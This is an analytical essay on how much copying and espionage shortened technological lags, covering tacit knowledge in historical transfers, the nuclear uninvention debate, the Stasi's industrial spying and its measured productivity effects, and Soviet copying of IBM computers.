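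Copiers could lack the right materials and tools as well as the skill. Sheffield's best steel was made from Swedish iron, but the French wanted to use French iron. ERIH notes that even experienced migrants struggled when the raw materials and tools differed from those at home. Before the French Revolution, Edward Chamberlain, an English manufacturer in Normandy, claimed to have made some steel, but he said he needed more workmen and material.

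The American cotton industry shows more clearly that copied machines were not enough without someone who had the skill to make them work. Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered spinning mill at Cromford in 1771. In the late 1780s the merchant Moses Brown and his partners in Rhode Island bought spinning machines that American mechanics had modelled on Arkwright's, but couldn't get them to work properly. Samuel Slater, who had served a long apprenticeship with one of Arkwright's partners, reached Rhode Island in January 1790 with no drawings. He rebuilt the machines with local craftsmen and was spinning cotton by December.

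Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, toured British factories between 1810 and 1812, memorised what he could of the power loom, and had one working at Waltham in 1814. He was not a mechanic and brought no British loom builder home, but he could hire Paul Moody, an experienced American machinist, because New England had by then been building cotton machinery for more than twenty years. If Lowell had returned with the same memories in 1790, he would probably have got no further than Brown's mechanics did.

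| Technology | First use | First working copy | Lag (years) | Who supplied the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-powered silk mill | Northern Italy, before 1607 | Derby, about 1721 | More than 110 | Lombe and Italian workmen |
| Huntsman's steel | Sheffield, early 1740s | Near Saint-Étienne, about 1820 | Almost 80 | Jackson |
| Water-powered cotton spinning | Cromford, 1771 | Pawtucket, Rhode Island, 1790 | 19 | Slater |
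| Power loom | Doncaster, about 1787 | Waltham, 1814 | About 27 | Moody |

These lags overstate how hard the copying was, because for many of those years nobody was seriously trying. The power loom also worked poorly until about 1803, so Lowell was only about ten years behind a useful version. Once someone with the right experience had started, Slater had a working copy in less than a year, Lowell in about two and the Lombes in perhaps four or five.

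### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) comes much closer than these episodes to showing exactly what drawings leave out, because Collins interviewed scientists while they were still trying to copy a device. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, in early 1968 and kept the work secret until announcing it in January 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He later interviewed scientists at five laboratories in North America as well.

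Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even when those included unpublished reports, and several had tried. Every laboratory that had succeeded had learned by visiting or telephoning people with a working laser, or by exchanging staff with them. Building one wasn't difficult by the standards of physics. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simpler version before could make another in a few days.

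Scientists left some of the gaps in the written sources deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove the work was done, but never enough for a reader to repeat it. Another scientist said he told visitors the truth, but not the whole truth. These gaps came from secrecy rather than tacit knowledge, so a spy who could read the laboratory's own notes might have filled some of them.

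Some details were missing from plans because the builders themselves did not know they mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a heavy capacitor in a laser. The circuit diagram was correct but didn't show distances, so anyone working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would then be too long, and the laser would fail. People who had visited a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

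The experts could also pass on unnecessary difficulties. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. A British group found these electrodes impossible to make. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

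He also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. This is a bad sign for espionage, since a spy or courier is usually in the same position.

Still, the delays were short. By the time of Collins's survey, 18 months after the announcement, British groups were already getting lasers to work. A British defence laboratory and a French one had built the more advanced version within six months of the Canadians. Collins mentions them when he acknowledges that a group could reinvent the device without reading about it.

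### What the Allies got from German files

After 1945 the Allies tried something similar on a large scale. American, British and French teams went through German factories and research institutes, copying documents onto microfilm. O'Reagan (2014) estimates in *Science, Technology, and Know-How* that American and British plans amounted to almost 13 million frames, which would have made a stack of paper about 1.4 kilometres high if printed.

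Few firms used most of this material. A roll of microfilm might hold a thousand pages in German, with a label that gave only the industry. Orders took more than a year to arrive. The Americans sent out lists of documents that their own staff then could not find. They came to depend on Dorothy Gordon, who had built up the department and remembered the history of nearly every report. In 1947 an American committee described "hundreds of tons of undigested data". During the oil crisis of the 1970s, researchers found German files on oil that almost nobody had touched.

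In a summary of his later book, *Taking Nazi Technology*, O'Reagan concludes that written reports were not enough, and that taking German technology meant working with Germans over a long period. He quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said in 1948 that "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person". O'Reagan's *British Postwar Scientific Exploitation, Intellectual Property Law, and Tacit Knowledge* describes how difficulties with written material led the British to a similar view. They turned towards know-how, and a government panel recruited German specialists for British firms.

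France relied on people more than its allies did. It sent students to train in German institutes while the German experts stayed where they were, according to Physics Today's *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*. O'Reagan found that the French effort was fruitful and that the American and British reports were relatively ineffective, according to a summary by the Consortium for History of Science, Technology and Medicine (2021).

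Nobody has a good figure for how much time this saved. Malone, in *Book Review*, notes that O'Reagan refuses to put a value on the gains but accepts that there is plenty of evidence for anyone who wants to call them enormous. According to Physics Today, the transfer let American engineers make full use of German methods in aerospace and chemicals. But German technicians had also gone to the United States, so the documents were not the only cause. One publisher who translated captured papers for industry found that demand soon disappeared. He said American companies had already acquired the know-how in them.

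The microfilm is weaker evidence than the lasers that tacit knowledge matters. Much of it failed to help because readers could not find, obtain or translate the right page, so they never found out what the page left out. A spy who steals a few well-chosen files does not have that problem, and text search and machine translation have since reduced it greatly for everyone else.

### Could the world forget how to build a bomb?

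In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons". If designing a bomb takes skills that people keep only through practice, a world that stopped practising could lose them. A government that wanted the bomb again would then have to reinvent part of it, even with the old documents. MacKenzie and Spinardi made the same case to newspaper readers in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

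The full argument, which also appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, cites the wartime physicists at Los Alamos, who knew the relevant physics but still found the job far harder than they had predicted, mostly for practical engineering reasons. It also cites later American designers, who told the two sociologists that computer models were only approximations and that a good designer needed judgement, which came from years of working beside experienced colleagues. Dennis adds that it took about ten years to train an excellent astrophysicist to design weapons, and that the United States had only about 50 weapons designers at the height of the Cold War.

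The third kind of evidence is the history of later programmes. The Soviet Union had Fuchs's description and took slightly longer than the original American project. If documents were enough, it should have finished much faster. Britain also set out to copy the American bomb, with the help of people who had worked on it. In 1944 its planners expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people. By early 1952 it had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. The bomb Britain tested was still not an exact copy. Pakistan reportedly had a proven Chinese design and still needed several years to master it.

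As MacKenzie concedes, the main weakness in these comparisons is that each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the dates do not show how long the design alone would have taken. Producing this material held up the Soviet and British projects for much of the time, and a lack of tacit knowledge about bomb design can't explain that part of the delay.

Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, avoids this problem because it could draw on the national stock of material. Its staff also had access to the documents at Los Alamos. It opened in September 1952, and its first two tests failed the following spring. In the first, the explosion did not even destroy the tower that held the device. Livermore had no success until March 1955, 30 months after it opened. But it was deliberately trying new ideas instead of copying Los Alamos, so the delay is better evidence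 about inventing without experience than about copying without it.

However, MacKenzie lists the Soviet Union, France and China as countries that succeeded without extensive personal contact with an earlier design team. All the overseas programmes also seem to have passed their first test, which he accepts as evidence against a strong version of his view. Carrigan (2007) notes in *Learning to build the bomb* that after the Soviet collapse, Western governments feared unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad, but no mass exodus to foreign weapons programmes took place. She found that successful countries had almost always used their own scientists, and that many of the first generation had trained in foreign laboratories, often under civilian programmes. South Africa, for instance, sent five future laboratory heads to Argonne, an American national laboratory.

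The objection refutes the claim that a copier must have the leader's own people, but it is weaker against the claim that a copier needs time to develop its own. Dennis takes this middle position, calling a lack of tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. The civilian training Carrigan describes also gives people tacit knowledge, since much of what they learn in a reactor laboratory applies to weapons.

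It is harder to say how much slower. The Soviet designers already had a description of the bomb, but they still took 33 months from the founding of their laboratory in April 1946 to solve its main problems. The young physicists of the Nth Country Experiment needed about 30 months to design a bomb on paper without any secrets. The two tasks were very different, but the similar times suggest that most of the Soviet effort went into making and testing parts, work that the stolen description could shorten only a little.

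The hydrogen bomb also fits the theory badly. Four countries followed the United States from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did it faster than the United States had. MacKenzie infers that tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first nuclear weapon than for later ones. By the time a country builds the later ones, it has a trained staff and so more absorptive capacity.

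### Years or months

The length of each trial helps to explain why the same kind of gap delayed the French steelmakers by decades and the laser builders by months. As a rough illustration, if plans leave out 20 details and a copier needs three trials to get each one right, the copier needs 60 trials. That takes 60 days if each trial lasts a day, but five years if each lasts a month. An experienced recruit who already knows 15 of the details would cut those five years to 15 months. Real teams can go faster by running trials side by side, but the search can take much longer if several details have to be right before anything works at all.

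The number of missing details depends partly on how new the field is. In a young field even the leader may not know which details matter, as with the lasers. Later, people write more down and manufacturers build the skill into equipment. In the 1930s physicists who wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire someone from the Berkeley laboratory that invented it. Dennis gives another example, PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands", but now it can buy a machine. A young field also helps the copier in one way, because the leader has had little time to build up skill.

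Buying equipment doesn't always make up for missing expertise. Before 1991, Iraq bought furnaces, presses and computer programs for its nuclear project from Western firms, and it had thoroughly searched the published literature. MacKenzie reports that a lack of skilled people still held the project back.

The length of each trial depends on the product. Someone building a laser can see right away whether it works, change something and try again the same day. Carrigan describes how Iranian engineers lost a number of centrifuges because technicians made a small mistake in handling the parts. Nobody had warned them about this, but they could keep testing, and finding the cause probably took them only weeks. It takes far longer to find out whether a new turbine blade will survive hundreds of hours in a jet engine. China struggled for a long time to match Russian engines that it could take apart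 whenever it liked, as one would expect when trials are that slow.

People who have done the work before reduce the number of trials a follower needs. Slater did this for Brown, and two German engineers did it for Soviet rocket builders when they traced a guidance fault in 1947. Chinese chipmakers have hired engineers from foreign rivals for the same reason. If such people are free to move, a follower may lose only months, and may not need to steal the plans at all. If they cannot move, or if the skill is spread over thousands of people in a large organisation, the follower has to train its own people, which usually takes years.

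## How much did East Germany's industrial espionage narrow its gap with the West?

East Germany had engineers who could use foreign technology, and for two decades its spies supplied them with Western documents and samples. The spies' register of what they obtained has survived, and the economists Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate how much the stolen information helped whole industries catch up.

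### The Stasi's science and technology branch

Early in the Cold War, the United States and its allies began to restrict exports to the communist countries, first of weapons and later of much civilian equipment that an army might also use. East German firms could not buy a good deal of the Western technology they wanted, so they came to rely on the Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, to steal it.

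The Sector for Science and Technology, the industrial espionage branch of the Stasi's foreign service, employed about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. It ran informants inside Western companies and universities. Most were salaried engineers or scientists, often of middle rank, according to Glitz and Meyersson (2017), an earlier draft of the study. One of them, Peter Köhler, worked for the American chipmaker Texas Instruments.

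When a document or sample arrived, an evaluator entered its date, source and a few keywords into a database called SIRA. The Stasi then passed the material to state firms and research institutes that might want it. SIRA lists 189,725 items from 1968 to 1989, nearly all of them from 1970 onwards. The yearly number peaked at 15,658 in 1988. Almost 3,000 informants contributed. Half of them sent four items or fewer, while one at the East German embassy in Washington sent 5,344.

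### From keywords to productivity

Glitz and Meyersson measured each industry's technical level by its total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They calculated TFP for 16 sectors in both East and West Germany from figures on output, workers and investment. The East German figures came largely from confidential statistical papers, which are more reliable than the figures the government published.

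To connect the stolen items with these sectors, Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched about half of them to one or more industries. An item with the keywords "microelectronics" and "crystal growing", for example, counted once for electronics and once for chemicals. They could place 151,627 items, but not others, such as one about excavators whose keywords were too rare. Of the items they placed, 100,279 were in electronics, which included computers and office machines, and 33,409 were in chemicals, the second-largest sector.

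They then tested whether the productivity gap in a sector shrank faster after the sector had received more information. For every three-year period they related the change in the gap to the information that had arrived in the previous three years. In simplified form, the published result is:

change in gap = −0.052 × information − 0.56 × gap at the start + other terms

The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German TFP. Information is the number of items received per million euros of East German output. The other terms include the difference in patent applications, which stands in for research spending because there are no consistent figures for it. A constant for each sector removes lasting differences between industries, and a constant for each period removes anything that affected all industries alike.

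The average sector received about 1.5 items per million euros of output in three years, with a standard deviation of 1.4. An increase of one standard deviation narrowed the gap by 1.4 × 0.052, or 7.3 percentage points, over the next three years. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022), a summary by an American technology policy institute, gives the same figure. The 2017 draft gave 6.9 points.

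### Did the information cause the gain?

East Germany made more small computers in years when its spies sent more reports about the American chipmaker Intel, according to a chart in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). The reports may have helped the factories, or planners may have been expanding the industry anyway and told the spies to support it.

Glitz and Meyersson tried to get round this with two instruments, meaning sources of variation in the flow of information that were unrelated to the planners' intentions. The first used only informants who were already active in 1970 and held their specialities fixed to predict how much information each sector would receive later. The Stasi could not have placed these people with the industrial priorities of the 1980s in mind. The second used productive informants who stopped reporting, perhaps because they retired,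 lost their jobs or feared arrest. A sector that lost such a source received less information for reasons that probably had little to do with its prospects.

Both instruments gave larger estimates than the main one of 0.052: 0.072 using the old informants and 0.120 using the departures. However, with only 16 sectors, the usual margins of error can be too narrow. On a stricter test, estimates this far from zero would turn up about 15% of the time even if espionage had no effect. The estimate using departures also changed sign when the economists used one-year periods instead of three-year ones.

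The 2017 draft also includes a placebo test of whether information flowing to East Germany predicted how fast 18 other developed countries caught up with West Germany. If the Stasi had simply collected more whenever West German industries were about to slow down, those countries would have seemed to gain too, but none did. The only estimate that stood out at all was for Luxembourg, and it was in the opposite direction. The test makes it unlikely that events in West Germany explain the result, but it cannot rule out that East German planners gave favoured sectors better managers and supplies along with more stolen papers.

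The main estimate also depends on some technical choices. It is more than a third smaller with one-year or five-year periods, and the stricter test no longer rules out chance. The same happens when counting items per worker instead of per million euros of output. Espionage probably raised East German productivity, since nearly all the estimates point that way, but the size of the effect is much less certain than a figure like 7.3 suggests.

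### Most of the papers hardly mattered

From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, giving its top grade, "very valuable", to only 2.8% of the graded items. In the 2017 draft, each of these had about 70 times the effect of an average item, while ordinary and "valuable" items had no clear effect. The published version also attributes the gains mainly to a few high-quality items. The grades were an imperfect guide, though, because low-graded items seemed to help more than those in the middle.

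Stolen information also helped most where East Germany was already fairly close to the West. When Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the gap, the effect per item in the closest group was about 12 times that in the most distant group, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. They suggest that the more advanced industries were better able to absorb and use outside knowledge.

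The Stasi nevertheless sent most of its information to electronics, which had one of the widest gaps of all 16 sectors.

### Fewer inventions at home

Sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. In the published version, one standard deviation more information meant about 0.2 fewer applications per million euros of output over three years, compared with an East German average of about 0.3. Firms seem to have substituted espionage for their own research, perhaps because asking the Stasi for a design was cheaper than developing one.

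Patents may exaggerate the loss, because an engineer who spends two years adapting a stolen process to East German materials does useful technical work but has little to patent. The Stasi counted lower research spending as a benefit and estimated the savings to the economy at about 75 million marks.

The American Economic Association puts the gain from the espionage at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The foreign intelligence service's operating budget in the late 1980s was far smaller, at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks a year, but it excluded what factories and institutes spent on turning the information into products.

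### How many years was it worth?

Glitz and Meyersson used their results to simulate an East Germany without industrial spies, and found that its TFP relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. They did not convert this into years, but it is roughly equal to 7 years of productivity growth at 2% a year, or 9.5 years at 1.5% (a ratio that is 13.3% lower is a difference of 0.143 in natural logarithms). East German TFP grew by around 1.3% a year, taking a simple average of the 16 sectors, which would make it 11 years.

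The draft of June 2017 implies far less time, even though its main regression was almost the same.

| | June 2017 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one standard deviation of information | 6.9 points | 7.3 points |
| East-to-West TFP ratio without espionage | 5.9% lower | 13.3% lower |
| Difference in logarithms | 0.061 | 0.143 |
| Years of growth at 2% a year | 3 | 7 |
| Years of growth at 1.5% a year | 4 | 9.5 |

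An intermediate draft from later in 2017 found that the gap with the West would have been 9.5% bigger without the spying, according to BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*.

The simulation changed more than the evidence between the June 2017 draft and the published version. The draft assumed that without spies East Germany would have done more research of its own, making up for part of the loss, but this lowered the estimate by only about 0.022. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the simulation's input. The draft used the effect on East German productivity alone, which was 0.027 per item, instead of the effect on the gap, which was 0.049. The published simulation seems to use the effect on the gap, which can also narrow when West German growth slows. The draft's choice is arguably better for estimating how much time East Germany saved, so the published figure of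 7 to 9.5 years is probably towards the high end, and three or four years is also quite plausible.

### A gain that needed constant spying

Whichever figure is right, it reflects continuous collection rather than a single theft that moved East Germany several years ahead. The Stasi had to keep collecting, and it received more than 8,000 items in an average year.

The published regression suggests how the gain built up. Suppose every sector receives the average of 1.5 items per million euros in each three-year period. The first batch adds 1.5 × 0.052, or 0.078, to the logarithm of East Germany's relative productivity. But in the regression, sectors that are further behind catch up faster, so a sector helped by spying then catches up more slowly on its own, and about 56% of any gain disappears within three years. At the end of the second period, East Germany keeps 0.44 × 0.078 from the first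 batch and gets another 0.078 from the second, for a total of 0.112. The total gets more than nine-tenths of the way to its limit in nine years. That limit is 0.078 / 0.56, or about 0.14, which is almost exactly the published result.

On this reading, East Germany got most of the benefit of spying in the first decade, and after that spying mainly kept the country from slipping back. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* describes the June draft's result as an extra income gain of 0.3% a year, which is a fair average but could suggest that the benefit kept growing at a steady rate.

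The 56% may be too high. If statisticians happen to understate a sector's output in one year, the sector will seem to catch up afterwards even if nothing has changed. Real gains would then last longer than the regression implies, and two decades of spying would have had a larger total effect. But some of the gains probably still faded, because stolen designs go out of date as the West develops new ones.

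### Electronics

The pattern was stronger in electronics, the industry that East German spies targeted most. In the June 2017 draft, West Germany's lead in the sector's TFP widened from 376% in 1972 to 416% in 1989. According to the simulation, it would have reached 562% without espionage. ITIF (2020) reported that the later 2017 draft credited espionage with a 41% increase in the sector's productivity.

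The difference between 416% and 562% is 0.25 in logarithms. West German productivity in electronics grew by about 2.7% a year, so the difference equals about nine years of West German growth.

That is probably too much. The simulation assumes that an item about electronics helped as much as an item about any other industry, relative to the sector's output. But stolen information helped least in the sectors that were furthest behind, and electronics was one of them. The sector also received more than three times as much information per million euros as the average one, and many of the later items may have repeated what its engineers already knew. Leaving electronics out of the draft's main regression lowered the estimate only slightly, from 0.049 to 0.043, so the general result does not depend on that sector.

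### Was the programme a success?

The historian Kristie Macrakis studied the same records and argued in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008) that the Stasi's scientific and technical espionage was ultimately a failure. The secrecy that high-tech spying required conflicted with the open discussion that good research needs, and East Germany's own innovation suffered as more money went into stealing technology. Glitz and Meyersson agreed about the harm to research, but wrote in their 2017 draft that the programme could "by all means be viewed as a success".

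Macrakis told the journal *Science* that their study had "basically quantified" what she had already done qualitatively, and Georgia Tech, her university, reprinted the remarks. She also acknowledged early successes, such as copying polyurethane. In her view, espionage reached its limits in the late 1970s and 1980s, when East Germany turned to advanced computing and memory chips, which needed far more investment.

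The two sides partly answer different questions. Glitz and Meyersson compared East Germany with how it would have done without spies, and found that it did better with them. Macrakis judged the programme by whether it gave the country strong technology of its own, which it did not. Meyersson seems to accept this. In a passage that OODA Loop, a security news site, quoted from the same article, he said of industrial espionage that "it's a way to keep up" and not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

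They may also disagree about a cost that the regression cannot measure. Glitz and Meyersson compared sectors with one another, and their constant for each period removes whatever affected all sectors equally. If the Stasi's secrecy made scientists everywhere in East Germany less productive, the estimated effect of espionage would not include that damage, and the net benefit to the country would be smaller than 13.3%. Nobody has measured this cost, so Macrakis could be right about it even if the study's numbers are all correct.

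### Carl Zeiss Jena

The optics company Carl Zeiss Jena was one of East Germany's best firms. In 2000 the researchers Bruce Kogut and Udo Zander compared it with its West German namesake in Oberkochen and credited the Jena firm with "remarkable competence" in innovation, considering that it operated under socialism. Historians now know that the Stasi supplied a significant part of what went into its innovations. Between 1977 and 1989 the company received stolen material worth more than 8 million West German marks, and the Stasi eventually set up a branch office there.

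Carl Zeiss Jena could request the technology it wanted. In November 1986 its head, Wolfgang Biermann, asked for documents and samples of an advanced memory chip, and informants supplied part of what he asked for between May and September 1988. Even a favoured company therefore waited at least 18 months, and its engineers still had to learn how to make the chip.

Macrakis could cite Zeiss as a good firm that became dependent on theft. But its engineers may also have been able to use stolen material because they were skilled, which would fit the finding that espionage helped most near the frontier. One company isn't enough to settle the matter, because nobody knows what Zeiss would have invented without the Stasi.

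The study also can't show that East Germany built any particular machine a given number of years sooner, because it measures only the productivity of whole sectors. It leaves out weapons, although "military technology" was the second most common keyword in the database. Spies may have saved a good deal of time in weapons development that didn't show up in civilian output.

After German unification in 1990, eastern firms lost their main source of foreign know-how and had to compete with western firms that had decades of research experience. Glitz and Meyersson raise the possibility that dependence on espionage contributed to the eastern economy's poor performance in those years, but their data end in 1989, so they leave the question open.

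## Why did the Soviet computer industry stay behind while it copied?

From the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies, including East Germany, built computers that imitated IBM's, using chips that imitated other American firms' designs. Copying spared them many decisions, but their first family of copies came out about seven years after the original, and the delay for their second was no shorter.

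### The decision to follow IBM

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers were mostly incompatible with one another, so customers had to write much of their own software and could rarely share it. Machines that worked like IBM's could run the programs that IBM and its customers had already written.

Accounts disagree about when Moscow decided to build such machines. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had leaked the plan about ten years earlier. Cappiello points to a 1967 Central Committee resolution. The official history gives December 1969, when the Soviet Union and five allies agreed to cooperate. They called the computers the Unified System, or ES in Russian, and Western analysts often called them Ryad,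 Russian for "row" or "series". If the decision came in 1967, about two of the seven years passed before the copying began.

Much of the copying did not depend on theft, so theft accounted for only part of the time that copying saved. IBM had permission to export some System/360 machines to Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could inspect them, and it published a great deal about its software. According to Time, KGB agents evidently also took one of the machines from West Germany. But the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that technical information, some of it public and some confidential, had helped the Soviet bloc more than IBM's hardware had.

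Soviet planners hoped to start series production of the Ryad computers in 1970, but in 1967 their factories were not yet mass-producing integrated circuits or the layered circuit boards that connect them, and their magnetic disks were at an early stage. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) reported that the work was at least three years late. A senior planner had spoken of making 12,000 to 15,000 modern computers between 1971 and 1975, but the agency expected only a few hundred Ryads in 1975. It added that having an IBM machine to inspect probably helped engineers build a prototype but did not help them move from the laboratory to mass production.

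### The lag from one generation to the next

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compared when American products and their Soviet equivalents first reached customers. The table combines the CIA's Soviet dates with the dates of the originals.

| American original | Available | Soviet-bloc copy | Available | Lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1965 | Ryad-1 | 1972 | 7 |
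| IBM System/370 | 1970–71 | Ryad-2 | 1977–79 | 7–8 |
| Intel 8080 processor | 1974 | K580 | 1978 | 4 |
| AMD 2901 processor | 1975 | K1804 | 1981 | 6 |
| Intel 8086 processor | 1978 | K1810 | 1983 | 5–6 |

Among smaller computers, the Soviet lag behind successive models of the PDP-11, a minicomputer from the American firm DEC, seems to have fallen from about five years to three. But the PDP-11 was an old design. DEC had introduced a more advanced type, the VAX, in 1978, and the CIA did not expect a Soviet equivalent until the end of 1985, which would be a lag of seven years. Soviet industry was also about ten years behind in fast magnetic disks and 18 in tape drives.

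These dates understate how far the copies lagged. The agency thought the lag in mainframes, the large computers that IBM specialised in, was about four years longer once it allowed for quantity, quality and cost. CNN Money (1985), drawing on the American specialists Seymour Goodman and William McHenry, reported that the leading Soviet machines were copies of models IBM had stopped making six to ten years earlier. Roald Sagdeev, who had advised the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev on science, later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years.

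### A copier on a fixed schedule

An example shows how a lag can stay the same for decades, and why estimates of it differ so much. Suppose a leader releases a new generation of computers every six years, in years 0, 6, 12 and 18. A copier starts work on each generation when it goes on sale and takes seven years to reproduce it.

| Generation | Leader's release | Copy, at 7 years each | Copy, at 5 years each | Copy, with one team at 7 years each |
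|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Year 0 | Year 7 | Year 5 | Year 7 |
| 2 | Year 6 | Year 13 | Year 11 | Year 14 |
| 3 | Year 12 | Year 19 | Year 17 | Year 21 |
| 4 | Year 18 | Year 25 | Year 23 | Year 28 |

If each copy takes seven years, it comes out seven years after the original. When the first copy arrives, the leader has already been selling the next generation for a year. The copier's customers keep buying that first copy until the second arrives in year 13, by which time the design is 13 years old. The lag is therefore seven years if measured by release dates, but anywhere from seven to 13 years if measured by the age of the design on sale.

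If stolen documents cut the copying time from seven years to five, each copy appears five years after the original, and the lag returns to seven years if the documents stop coming.

Even to keep the lag constant, the copier needs a second team, because it must start on generation 2 in year 6, before it has finished generation 1. A copier with a single team starts a year late and falls another year behind with each generation. In 1980 the CIA predicted that the lag in mainframes would grow, and that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using computers like Western ones of the early 1970s. The dates available in 1985 still showed a lag of seven to eight years, though the agency again expected it to grow.

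A copier can catch up by working faster than the leader or by starting before the leader's product goes on sale. Soviet planners tried the second approach in the mid-1970s, when they asked the KGB for information about IBM's new projects as well as its current machines. But a copier that needs seven years to copy a machine would still be four years behind if it got the plans three years before release.

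### Why copying stayed slow

Working out a circuit took less time than learning to manufacture it. The CIA estimated that a Soviet team could reverse engineer an American microprocessor in one to four years, yet most copies appeared four to seven years after the original. Soviet engineers first tried to copy the circuits of Texas Instruments' 7400 family of chips exactly, but they ran into production trouble and added a transistor to make the chips fast enough. American firms got the same speed by adding gold to part of the chip, which required finer control of the manufacturing process.

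Small output made Soviet chipmaking harder to improve. American chipmakers attributed much of their high yield (the share of chips that work) to making chips in very large numbers, which reveals faults in the process quickly. Companies outside the communist countries shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Published information could also mislead Soviet designers. Those who designed the ES-1050, one of the largest early Ryads, used circuit boards with 12 layers, probably because Western articles had praised such boards. American engineers had since become less keen on them because each extra layer lowered the yield. They typically used no more than four layers for similar circuits. For long periods after installation, some ES-1050s barely worked.

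Buying a complete factory did not solve the problem either. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which stores data on wires with a magnetic coating. The firm gave up the product that same year. The plant could in theory make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. The CIA traced the shortfall to poor Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment.

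Operating systems, which manage the computer itself, were harder to copy than application programs. Even a novice could copy an application immediately once two machines were compatible, but IBM's operating systems had to work with Soviet hardware that differed from IBM's in many small ways. Western experts judged that the Soviet bloc took about as long to reproduce these systems as IBM had taken to write them. Managers also struggled to motivate young programmers to do such tedious work.

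Ryad drew effort away from other designs. Moscow persuaded its allies to give their own computer plans less priority, although four of them held licences for Western-style machines that were incompatible with Ryad. By 1980 the programme accounted for essentially all of the bloc's work on general-purpose computers. Designers who might have developed a successor were instead copying IBM's previous product. The CIA had warned in 1973 that Soviet industry would tend to freeze the design and so remain behind.

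Copying was one cause, but the industry had other problems that would have slowed original Soviet designs too. Secrecy led institutes to duplicate one another's work, and designers handed over products that factories could not make. Managers had little reason to risk missing their production quotas for a new model. According to the CIA (1987), a Soviet manager's main challenge was to secure equipment, materials and labour, while an American manager spent much of the day on information about markets and technology.

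### Export controls and smuggled equipment

The Western allies coordinated their export restrictions through the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom. In *The Farewell Dossier*, Weiss describes a review of computer exports he ran for President Nixon. It led in March 1974 to rules that allowed sales of somewhat more powerful computers but banned the largest ones and restricted the technology for making them. The American government reasoned that a finished computer would help a rival industry less than the means of making more.

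Soviet buyers got around the controls with false export papers, front companies and smugglers. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), they obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chip-making equipment from the early 1970s to the early 1980s, some of it legally. The report said this equipment was largely responsible for cutting the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

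If that is right, the equipment helped much more than the stolen designs, because factories could use it for every later chip. But the size of the change is doubtful, because the first K580s, which appeared in 1978, were only four years behind Intel, and later copies were no closer. The Pentagon also had a reason to stress what smuggled equipment could do, since it wanted tighter export controls. It warned that the gap might soon widen, because newer chips had hundreds of thousands of connections to trace and more complex production steps to master.

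### The East German megabit chip

By the end of 1984 American and Japanese firms had made prototypes of a one-megabit memory chip, which holds about a million bits. At a ceremony in September 1988, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena gave the East German leader, Erich Honecker, one of the first East German samples. East Germany was only about four years behind in making prototypes.

East Germany was much further behind in production. Japanese firms had been making megabit chips in volume since about 1986, but East Germany had made only limited batches by the time it ceased to exist in 1990, when its rivals were already moving on to chips with four times the capacity. In October 1989 the state planning chief, Gerhard Schürer, told the party leadership that East German microelectronics cost several times as much as elsewhere and needed subsidies of more than three billion marks a year.

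Zeiss had received the Stasi's documents and samples only in the few months before the ceremony. Even if they helped with the sample, they could not replace years of practice in raising the factory's yield. This also helps explain why electronics stayed far behind even though, as Glitz and Meyersson found, stolen information raised East German productivity overall.

### How Moscow counted its gains

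In 1981 President Mitterrand told President Reagan that French intelligence had a source in the KGB. The source was Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer code-named Farewell, who evaluated stolen technology and had passed on about 4,000 photographed documents. The Pentagon's 1985 report probably drew heavily on these documents. Robert Gates, then a senior CIA official, hinted at who had written the report when he sent out copies, telling recipients that they might find its style "familiar" (Gates, 1985, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*).

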